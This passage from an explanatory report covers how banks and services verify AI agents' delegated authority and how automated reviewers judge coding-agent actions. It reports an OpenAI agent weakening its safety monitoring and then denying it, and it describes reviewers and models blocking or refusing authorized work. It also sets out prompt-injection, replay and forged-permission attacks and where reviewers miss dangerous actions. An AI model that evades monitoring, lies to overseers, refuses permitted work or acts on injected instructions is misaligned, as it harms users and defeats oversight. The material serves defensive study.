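All the restrictions in a macaroon must hold at once, so simply adding the manager's approval to the €500 credential would send her every small invoice too. Her software can instead make two credentials from sig₁. The routine credential has the restriction "amount ≤ €500". The exceptional credential has "amount ≤ €10,000" and also requires her approval. A €480 invoice needs only the routine credential. The €4,800 invoice goes as follows:

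1. The agent's client presents the routine credential. The signature is valid, but the amount is too high, so the bank refuses.
2. The client finds that the exceptional credential allows the amount but needs a discharge. It sends the approval service the encrypted condition and the payment details.
3. The service shows the manager the payment, including the new account number ending in 0962.
4. If she approves, the service issues a discharge restricted to €4,800, that account, one payment number and the next 15 minutes.
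5. The client ties the discharge to the exceptional credential, for instance by hashing their two signatures together, and sends both to the bank.
6. The bank verifies both macaroons, checks the payment against every restriction in them and records the payment number as used.

If she phones the supplier and then refuses, the agent gets no discharge and cannot use the exceptional credential. The service must write the restrictions from the same details it displays, as with a hashed approval.

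The payment number in step 4 makes the approval single-use. Tying the discharge to the credential in step 5 only stops another service that receives the discharge from using it elsewhere.

### A proposal designed for AI agents

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, adapted existing login technology to show a service that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed. They use three tokens:

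- The user's ID token identifies the manager, as in an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, states the limits and gives conditions such as an expiry time.

The manager signs the delegation token herself, so the bank can check her signature on the limits. Under RFC 8693, the bank instead relies on the authorization server's statement that she delegated the authority. The proposal still depends on a login provider to establish whose signature it is.

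The agent-ID token is useful because some agents can't do everything their users can. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's AI assistant logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video assessment that the text-only agent can't process. The doctor overlooks a standard caveat in the agent's report and trusts an incomplete recommendation. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitation, it could have requested human review of the video.

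### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds delegation into online shopping. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the protocol works and how attackers could abuse it.

AP2 records the user's authorization in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorized a purchase, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the user authorized the payment. Each kind has an open form, which sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase.

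If the manager is present while an agent buys a printer, she approves the closed mandates directly:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. The agent prepares both closed mandates, each containing a hash of that checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", which AP2 assumes no language model controls, displays the mandates and obtains her consent. It then has them signed with either her own credential or a key belonging to a trusted agent provider.
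4. A credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and starts the payment.

If an agent provider's key signs the mandates, the merchant has to trust that the provider obtained the user's consent. Whichever key signs them, this flow is close to the phone approvals described earlier, because the user sees the actual purchase.

If she is going to be absent, she delegates instead:

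1. She approves open mandates for, say, a printer costing up to €500. They include the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
2. She leaves, and the agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the checkout as before.
3. The agent creates the closed mandates, links each to its open mandate and signs them with its own key.
4. The merchant and the credential provider check the signatures, the links and whether the purchase is within her limits.

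A €600 printer would fail the last check, and the agent would need a new approval from the manager.

Mandates also need protection against replay. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), an eBay paper, examined AP2 before version 0.2 and found that the protocol did not require services to mark a mandate as used when they accepted it. An attacker could copy a valid mandate from a debugging log and submit it again before it expired, causing a second payment. An honest agent could also cause a second payment by retrying after a network failure.

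Lan and colleagues added a verifier with two further checks. One compares the task, agent, merchant and scope with a hash in the signed mandate, so nobody can redirect the mandate to another merchant. The other accepts each mandate's one-time number only once, even if several copies arrive together. In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped no attacks, while the new one stopped them all without rejecting any legitimate requests.

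The first result was inevitable because the simpler verifier could not detect a replay. The overhead is more informative, at about 3.8 milliseconds per request with 10,000 transactions a second. The published algorithm has one remaining problem. It uses up the number before forwarding the payment, so if the merchant's system then crashes, the verifier will reject a legitimate retry as a replay.

Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against replay. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements allow each closed mandate to authorize only one purchase. An open mandate can support several purchases if its terms permit that and the combined spending stays within its budget, so someone has to keep a running total.

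### What the proof guarantees

Proof of delegation can show who delegated what authority, to whom and within what limits. The bank learns that the manager authorized this agent to make payments of a certain kind, that the proposed payment is of that kind, and that the authority was still valid when the bank last checked.

Whether a proof of delegated authority names the agent and limits its spending depends on the design. A macaroon is a bearer credential, so it doesn't have to name the agent. An RFC 8693 token can name the agent but may not include a spending limit. AP2's open mandates do both by including the agent's key and the user's constraints.

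Passing the check can still be weak evidence that a payment is authorized. Suppose that 95% of the firm's legitimate payments fall within the manager's limits, and 20% of unauthorized ones do. Legitimate payments are then 4.75 times as likely to pass as unauthorized ones, which is the likelihood ratio. If fraudsters learn about the limit and keep 95% of their invoices below €500, the ratio falls to 1 and the proof no longer helps the bank identify fraudulent payments. The limit still caps the loss from each payment.

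The five cases show where the protection ends. The table assumes that the bank enforces a €500 limit on each payment and that the manager's grant doesn't specify an account number:

| Case | Unwanted payment of €4,800 | Unwanted payment of €480 |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager agent | Stopped | Goes through |
| Honest mistake | Stopped | Goes through |
| Prompt injection | Stopped | Goes through |
| Misaligned model | Stopped | Goes through |
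| Impostor with a stolen credential | Stopped | Stopped only if the credential also requires the agent's key |

In the first column, neither the agent's reason for making the payment nor its reading of the limit matters. An agent that applies the €500 limit to each line of the invoice still can't pay the €4,800 total at once. A limit on total payments is also needed to stop it from paying in instalments.

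An impostor who copies an agent's token usually doesn't have the agent's private key, so the token is useless to them if the bank requires a fresh signature from that key. Without this requirement, a thief can use a stolen macaroon just as the agent would, although restricting the macaroon to one network address would make that harder.

### Genuine proof in a misled agent's hands

Prompt injection can defeat proof of delegation without breaking the cryptography. If a fraudster uses a forged invoice for €480 to trick the accounts agent into paying, the agent presents the credential that the manager actually gave it. The signature, the agent's identity and the amount are all correct. The agent is a confused deputy, because it uses the manager's authority on the fraudster's behalf.

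Surapani and colleagues explain this by separating two records a service would need. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, while the provenance graph records where information came from and where it can go. Proof of delegation covers only the delegation graph, so it can't show that the account number came from an email attachment.

AP2 has the same gap. Its mandates protect the details of a purchase after someone signs them, but product listings, tool results and messages between agents can influence the purchase before the signing. Hidden text in a listing might lead the agent to choose a poor printer at €499 over a better one at €300. The closed mandate would then be valid evidence of a purchase that the manager wouldn't have wanted.

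Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial system with its own fraud checks.

Tighter limits can still stop the agent from carrying out many injected instructions. If the manager's grant names the supplier's usual account, ending in 7731, the agent can't send even €48 to the fraudster's account. This is probably the most useful restriction she could add. It would also stop a legitimate payment after the supplier changes banks, but that is a good time for the agent to ask her.

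An attacker could still do damage within that limit, for example by getting the agent to pay a disputed invoice to the real supplier. South and colleagues argue more generally that structured limits restrict what an agent can do even when someone has tricked it, but can't ensure that it uses its remaining permissions well.

### Long delegation chains

The accounts agent may pass part of its job to another agent. Suppose the firm lets the manager approve payments up to €2,000, she sets a €500 limit for the accounts agent, and it sets a €200 limit for a sub-agent. The sub-agent's authority should be the lowest limit in the chain, €200. Neither the manager nor the accounts agent can pass on more authority than they were given.

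Macaroons enforce this rule only for restrictions already in the credential. With token exchange, enforcement depends on the authorization server. Jones and colleagues mention that the new token might be narrower than the old one, but their standard leaves the trust model and most of the policy to whoever deploys it.

A token can record the chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. The outermost field identifies the current agent, and the inner ones identify earlier agents. Under the standard, however, the inner fields are only informational, and a service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. If the bank distrusts an agent in the middle of the chain, it can't refuse the payment based on the inner fields without violating the standard.

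Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating the path through several exchanges. To fix this, their draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. That draft expired on 1 November, and the one by Prasad and colleagues is due to expire on 17 December.

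Even a perfectly preserved delegation chain may not be enough to prove authority. In a survey of recent designs, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to send it to someone else. The accounts agent may be allowed to read the firm's invoices but not to share them with a sub-agent run by another company. The grant has to specify whether the agent may delegate, and to whom.

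### Revocation and stale authority

Authority can also end early. Suppose the accounts agent exchanges its token at 9:55 for a new one that lasts an hour, and the manager withdraws her permission at 10:00. The new token may keep working until 10:55. An exchange under RFC 8693 doesn't closely link the old and new tokens, so cancelling the first doesn't automatically cancel the second. If a sub-agent exchanges the new token again at 10:50, the authority could last even longer, unless the server checks the original grant.

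Birgisson and colleagues list four general ways to deal with revocation:

- The service can issue credentials that last only seconds or minutes.
- A credential can require recent evidence that it is still valid.
- The service can consult an outside record, such as a list of cancelled credentials.
- The system can split a credential into parts and require the agent to collect a fresh part before each use.

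Third-party restrictions can do several of these at once. The manager's software could require a fresh discharge from a service that checks whether she has withdrawn her permission. The service could answer automatically at night, so she wouldn't be woken to approve a routine payment. If the service were unavailable, the agent couldn't make any payments.

Revocation gets harder when an agent has authority from several people. If the manager and a director have both delegated to the accounts agent, cancelling the manager's grant shouldn't cancel the director's. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats each grant as a link in a network. When someone removes a link, an agent keeps its access as long as another independent path is valid. The bank then has to check which path each payment uses, or the agent could continue the manager's cancelled task on the director's authority.

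Sometimes nobody cancels a permission that should no longer apply. If the firm cuts the manager's limit from €2,000 to €100, the accounts agent's limit should fall to €100 too, but its existing credential still allows €500. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message waiting in a queue when the recipient's contact details change. They also note that a sub-agent may continue working after the agent that assigned its task has changed its plan.

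A service can avoid relying on old credentials by checking current permissions whenever an agent acts. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat each delegation as a condition that the service evaluates at the time of the request. For example, an employee might let an agent read her email only from inside the company network. Ibrahim and Li's system checks for a valid chain of delegations from the user to the agent and also applies the organization's existing access rules. If a manager delegates payments to an agent, a change to the manager's own limit could therefore affect the agent's next payment.

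Checking an agent's status for every payment takes longer and makes payments depend on another system. In ChainIT's design, Blackburn and colleagues vary the check with the risk. A low-risk payment can rely on a recent saved copy of the agent's status, while a high-risk one may require a live check. If the saved copy can be up to ten minutes old, a cancelled permission might work for another ten minutes. That may be acceptable for a €20 payment to a familiar supplier, but probably not for €4,800 to a new account.

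### From the manager's words to a rule

These designs all enforce a rule that software can read, but the manager gave her instruction in ordinary language. "Pay the supplier's usual invoices, up to €500 each" is ambiguous. The limit could apply to each invoice or each payment, and it may or may not include tax. "Usual" could refer to the goods, the amount or the bank account.

South and colleagues think that natural language is too imprecise to enforce on its own. They recommend having a language model turn the user's instruction into a structured rule, which the user reviews and corrects. In their example, a user lets an agent use the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks "financials2023". If the rule allows everything else in the project, the agent will have access to "financials2024" as soon as someone creates it. The user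 might not notice this when reviewing the rule, because it is correct for the folders that exist at the time.

One recommendation is to write rules about resources, such as files and accounts, instead of trying to describe every permitted task. If a manager tells an agent to pay for "usual" supplies from a vendor whose account ends in 7731, the bank can reliably check the account number but can't easily check whether the supplies are usual. A payment can therefore satisfy a rule that covers only the account and still break the manager's instruction.

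South and colleagues left it to future work to test how reliable the translation is. Cryptography can't correct a bad translation. If a model writes €5,000 instead of €500 and the manager misses the extra zero, every later credential will contain the wrong limit.

Reviewing a payment rule is another approval, with some of the same weaknesses, but the user has to do it only once and can choose a quiet moment. The software could help by applying the draft rule to last year's payments and showing her which ones it would have allowed. She may spot a payment to the wrong account in that list more easily than a mistake in the rule itself.

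## Asking for a justification, and who should judge it

The manager's limits don't cover the €4,800 invoice, so the accounts agent can't answer the bank's challenge with proof of delegation. The bank could instead ask the agent to justify the payment, and judge the answer without waking anyone. Hospitals and database operators have long asked people for such reasons. How well this works depends on who gives the reason and what happens to someone who gives a false one.

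### Access by stated purpose

Privacy policies often restrict what people may use data for, as well as who may read it. A shop's customers might let it use their addresses for deliveries but not for advertising. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) describes a database designed to enforce such restrictions. Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones, and each query must state its purpose. An employee who wants customers' names for an advertising campaign would add "FOR marketing" to the query.

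The purposes form a tree, in which "marketing" divides into direct marketing and marketing by third parties. Permission for a general purpose covers everything below it, while a prohibition also blocks the more general purposes above it. If a customer forbids only third-party marketing, the database rejects a query "for marketing" because that could include the forbidden kind, so the employee has to specify direct marketing.

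This catches vague reasons but not false ones. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that asking users to state their purpose requires complete trust in them. They suggest that an administrator could instead register a program under a single purpose, if the program is too limited to do anything else, or that the database could infer the purpose from the circumstances. For example, if someone in the shipping department opens a customer's address in a particular application during working hours, the purpose is probably shipping.

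Registration would suit a program that can only match invoices to orders, but not a general-purpose agent with access to the firm's email and bank account, because such an agent could use the same permission for almost anything.

### Breaking the glass in a hospital

Many hospitals have a "break-glass" procedure that lets staff override the normal controls on records in an emergency, when they can't always wait for someone to approve access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions as a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a later review.

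Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, describe a version designed for a university hospital in Porto, where more than 500 doctors used the electronic records every day. Most doctors could not open especially sensitive information, such as HIV results. If one of them tried, the procedure was as follows:

1. The system finds that the doctor lacks permission.
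2. It tells the doctor that they can open the record anyway, but that it will record everything they do.
3. It waits until the doctor chooses a reason and agrees to break the glass, or gives up.
4. If the doctor agrees, it opens the record and notifies the doctor's superiors.
5. It logs the notifications and the doctor's actions, so that the hospital can later decide whether the access was justified.

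The doctor can open the record by choosing any reason, and the choice matters only afterwards, when somebody can compare it with what happened. This makes sense when a delay could kill a patient, but it suits the €4,800 payment poorly. Delaying the payment overnight might cost the firm a late fee, whereas the fraudster may have emptied the account by the time an auditor reads the agent's reason.

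Someone also has to carry out the later review. Ferreira and colleagues, whose system was not yet in full use, worried that managers would get too many notifications to bother checking them. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, found a similar problem in one hospital's access logs. Staff used the exception procedure so often that it was no longer exceptional, and the log was too large, with too many predefined or uninformative reasons, to feasibly audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites Norwegian research in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves.

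Rostad and Edsberg could still use the informative reasons to identify which exceptions the hospital should turn into ordinary permissions.

### Why people's reasons are worth something

A doctor who invents a reason risks losing their job. In criminology, deterrence theory holds that people are less likely to break a rule when punishment is severe, certain and swift. For *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019) surveyed 303 employees of a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who expected more severe or more certain punishment for breaking the privacy rules were more likely to say they intended to follow them. The survey measured intentions, though, and people may not admit to planning a violation.

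In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) measured whether employees repeated unauthorized access after a warning. Over seven months, a monitoring system at a large American medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had noticed and that unauthorized access was a privacy violation. Only 4 of them (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 employees (40%) who got no email.

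The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so just learning that someone was watching seems to have been enough. The article calls the trial nonrandomized but also says the hospital chose the recipients at random, so it isn't clear how comparable the groups were, though the gap between them is very large.

### What remains when a model gives the reason

An AI agent has no job or medical licence to lose. The firm can withdraw its access, and a court might make the company that runs it pay damages. These threats give people a reason to build and supervise agents carefully, but they are unlikely to influence the justification an agent writes. Developers can train models to be honest, but the bank cannot easily check how well that training worked on the agent it is dealing with.

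Producing a false reason is also much easier for a language model, which can write a plausible case for almost any payment within seconds. If the bank rejects it, the agent can write another, using any explanation the bank gives to fix the problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied it.

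The agent's reason can still expose an honest mistake. If the accounts agent writes that the €500 limit applies to each line of the invoice, anyone who knows the manager's instruction can see the error. A recorded reason may also help an investigator later. But neither use protects the bank from a fraudster who has dictated the reason through the invoice. To protect against that, the agent has to point to something the bank can check.

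### Reasons that a checker can verify

Suppose the agent gives one of these two answers:

- "The firm urgently needs this equipment, and the supplier has confirmed its new bank details."
- "Purchase order 2217."

The second answer is less persuasive than the first but more useful, because software outside the agent's control can fetch order 2217 from the firm's purchasing system and compare it with the invoice.

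*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) uses a hospital's database, instead of asking employees, to explain why they opened patients' records. It looks for a chain of entries that connects the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. An appointment with Dr. Mike, who works in Dr. Dave's department, also connects Alice to Dr. Dave. An appointment with an unrelated doctor wouldn't explain why Dr. Dave opened her record.

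Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on more than 4.5 million accesses at the University of Michigan Health System and could explain over 94% of them. An auditor could then concentrate on the rest, a much smaller set but still about 270,000 accesses.

Some connections between an employee and a patient are better evidence than others that an access was legitimate. One proposed explanation for an access is that the employee had opened the same patient's record before. This makes sense for a doctor who is following up on a case, but it would also let one improper access excuse all the later ones.

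An agent's evidence is worth little unless the checker fetches it from the original source, because the agent can misquote or invent a record. Neither the agent nor anyone influencing it should be able to create or change the record. If the accounts agent can create purchase orders, an instruction hidden in an invoice can make it create order 2217 and then cite it as evidence.

Suppose that 90% of legitimate large invoices and 5% of forged ones match an order that a person entered. A match is then 18 times as likely for a legitimate invoice as for a forged one. If the agent can create orders, forged invoices might also match 90% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.

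The record must also support the doubtful part of the action. A genuine order for a €4,800 printer shows that the firm owes somebody €4,800, but not that the account ending in 0962 belongs to the supplier. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox may know about the order and write a matching invoice. The bank would need a different record, such as a note from an employee who had phoned the supplier about its new account.

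### An automated reviewer

Often there is no record, such as a purchase order, to check. When a coding agent tries to delete a branch, the best evidence of permission may be a message the user typed an hour earlier. Someone or something has to decide whether that message covers the deletion. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an automated reviewer to do this for Claude Code, as part of a setting called auto mode.

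An action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo. Narrow permissions that the user has already granted also apply. Auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
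2. All other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, a second stage examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, without trying to get around the block.

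The reviewer works from a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or disabling logs, with a few exceptions. It then considers what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized unless the user said otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. The reviewer is also supposed to judge an action by what it does, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the script.

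When an agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the sub-agent does may look authorized. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's message. Before the results go back to the agent, the reviewer also checks what the sub-agent did.

### What the reviewer gets to read

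Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and withholds the agent's own messages and the results that tools return. In effect, this removes the justification from the process.

Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of information. When the reviewer received the agent's text and the tool results as well, it did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent more opportunity to influence the decision. When the reviewer received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons and doesn't say whether the agent's text or the tool results did more harm.

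Leaving out tool results also keeps most prompt injections away from the reviewer, since they usually arrive in those results. If a file contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow them, the reviewer hasn't read the file and can still block the transmission because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any.

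Because of this omission, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got the job's number from a database or made it up.

### How often it was wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
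|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage made the reviewer much less annoying but noticeably less safe. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Even so, an approval from this reviewer is more informative than one from the average user, with a likelihood ratio of about 5.9 (0.996 ÷ 0.17) compared with 1.12 in the earlier example of human approvals. The reviewer's refusals are more informative still. If 1% of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its refusals would be correct. These calculations are rough because the ordinary and overeager actions came from different collections.

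In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's real consent to something else as covering it. For example, one user told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code). The agent took this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the code's history, and the reviewer agreed. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

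A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the €4,800 invoice. The manager did tell the agent to pay this supplier, and the reviewer could read that as consent to pay the supplier's "new" account.

### Changes since March

Before making auto mode the default in August, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, try to defeat the reviewer. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mostly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

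Apollo tested the new version partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, while the 52 overeager actions came from agents trying to help.

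Anthropic also added a rule that the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asked for it. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewer also receives a report of the changes at risk. In late October, Anthropic began extending auto mode from Claude Code to most of its other apps.

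In a separate test of prompt injection, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 720 attacks against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is limited evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without permission checks, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own reviewer switched on.

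OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do, while a second agent decides whether an action may cross the boundary. The second agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI says this agent approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Like people's approval rates, that number alone can't show how many dangerous actions get through.

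### Ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target

A harder test for reviewers is an action that looks routine but exceeds the user's authority. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent received 128 jobs, such as cancelling computing tasks, restarting services and deleting old files. Every job had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change.

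In one job, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. According to the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

Across all the jobs, the reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized actions. The likelihood ratios are about 1.2, 0.9 and 1.0, so an approval was almost no evidence that an action was within scope.

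Stronger models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same actions to a more capable model from each company, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats no answer as a refusal. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

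Giving reviewers more information didn't help either, at least at first. In a common test with nine models, reviewers missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions with the usual inputs and 62% when they also received tool results.

These results are compatible with the study of 1,053 testers, in which Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89% of plainly dangerous commands. A reviewer can recognize a dangerous command without knowing much about the user's wishes. But deleting an old experiment file is normally fine, and is wrong only because the file belongs to someone else and the user wanted to keep other people's files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A reviewer couldn't have known those rules, although it could have asked the user or refused when the request was unclear.

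### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. For the experiment files, it said that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and component. They submitted the same recorded actions again, with and without the added sentence:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated | Likelihood ratio, scope stated |
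|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% | 12 |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% | 3.7–4.9 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% | 4.9 |

Reviewers don't always give the same answer twice, so the figures for the original requests differ a little from those in the first run. The improvement is far larger than that variation, and this time both kinds of error fell, so there was no trade-off.

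The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the agents repeated all the jobs with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of jobs that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

Real users won't do quite so well. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete, but a manager who writes her own limits may forget one. The jobs also came from a benchmark that leaves requests vague on purpose, which probably makes the original miss rates higher than in everyday work. All the out-of-scope actions came from agents that were trying to do what the user asked. An agent under an attacker's influence might ignore the stated scope, and then only the reviewer or a machine-readable limit could stop it.

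Two kinds of mistake remained after the scope was clear. One involved commands that didn't identify their target well. For example, a command to cancel job 48213 doesn't name the job's owner, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't apply a rule about ownership. In the common test, reviewers that knew the rule missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't read tool results and 4% when they could.

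Anthropic withholds tool results from the reviewer, but the reviewer needs to know who owns the job. The text that contains the owner's name could also contain an attacker's instructions. A reasonable compromise is for ordinary code to look up the owner and pass only the name to the reviewer. Anthropic already does something similar when it reports which unsaved changes a command would discard.

The other mistake was to let low risk make up for missing authority. Codex's reviewer gives each action separate ratings for authorization and risk. In one round of the test, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible. A bank that reasoned this way might let the accounts agent send €48 to the fraudster's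 account.

### When the agent judges its own authority

Some agents have no separate reviewer, so the model has to decide for itself whether a request is authorized. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well ten models do this. It has 135 pairs of situations that differ only in one fact about authority. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo comes from a verified manager in one version and from an unverified outsider in the other. The model passes only if it sends the list in the first case and not in the second.

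The models passed only 5.8% of pairs, all by chance, when they didn't receive the fact that distinguished the two cases. They passed 49% when they received a label showing who had written each document and a list of what the user could do. With this information, they carried out 14% of the unauthorized requests, down from 60%, but still failed 37% of the authorized ones, about as many as before. They sometimes refused because the data seemed sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it.

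Siu and colleagues also calculated that if a perfect check blocked every unauthorized action, the models would still pass only 63% of pairs, because a check cannot carry out a legitimate action that the agent never attempts. A firm with such a check might therefore block every unauthorized payment but leave a third of its bills unpaid.

Ordinary code can check limits like the manager's more reliably than a model can, but it can't easily determine which document led the agent to make a payment, so a model may still have to interpret the labels. An attacker can imitate the labels too. When Siu and colleagues put false labels and permissions inside documents, the models obeyed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 forged permissions.

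## Attestation: proof of what software is running

When the bank asks the accounts agent for a justification, the answer doesn't show what software wrote it. The agent might be running the model that the firm tested, a cheaper substitute, or the right model with an altered system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Attestation can settle this with signed evidence about the software. Some websites already use it to check that a passkey is on a trustworthy device.

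### One exchange, step by step

Remote attestation lets one computer check the software on another without physical access to it. Much of the vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to allow.

For the €4,800 payment, the attester is the computer running the accounts agent and the relying party is the bank. The verifier could be a service that the bank runs itself or one that it trusts:

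1. The agent asks for the payment. The bank gets a fresh random number from the verifier and sends it to the agent's computer.
2. A protected component of that computer has already measured the software by hashing it as it loaded. The component now signs the hashes and the random number with a key held in the hardware.
3. The agent's client sends this evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier.
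4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the random number is the one it issued. It then compares the hashes with its reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
5. The verifier sends the bank a signed result, such as "approved accounts agent, on genuine hardware".
6. The bank applies its own rules to the result and decides whether to make the payment.

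Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because the bank acts like an employer who checks a candidate's claims with the institutions involved. In their passport model, the agent gets a result from the verifier first and can show it to several services. This saves the bank some work, but the result may be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

An agent cannot be trusted to measure itself, because an altered agent could report the approved hash. Computers often prevent this by measuring software in layers. Permanent code in the hardware measures the program that starts the computer, that program measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can then measure the agent.

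As with a passkey, the random number shows only that the signature is recent. If the computer measured the agent at 8:00 and someone altered the agent in memory at noon, evidence signed at 14:00 could still contain the 8:00 hash.

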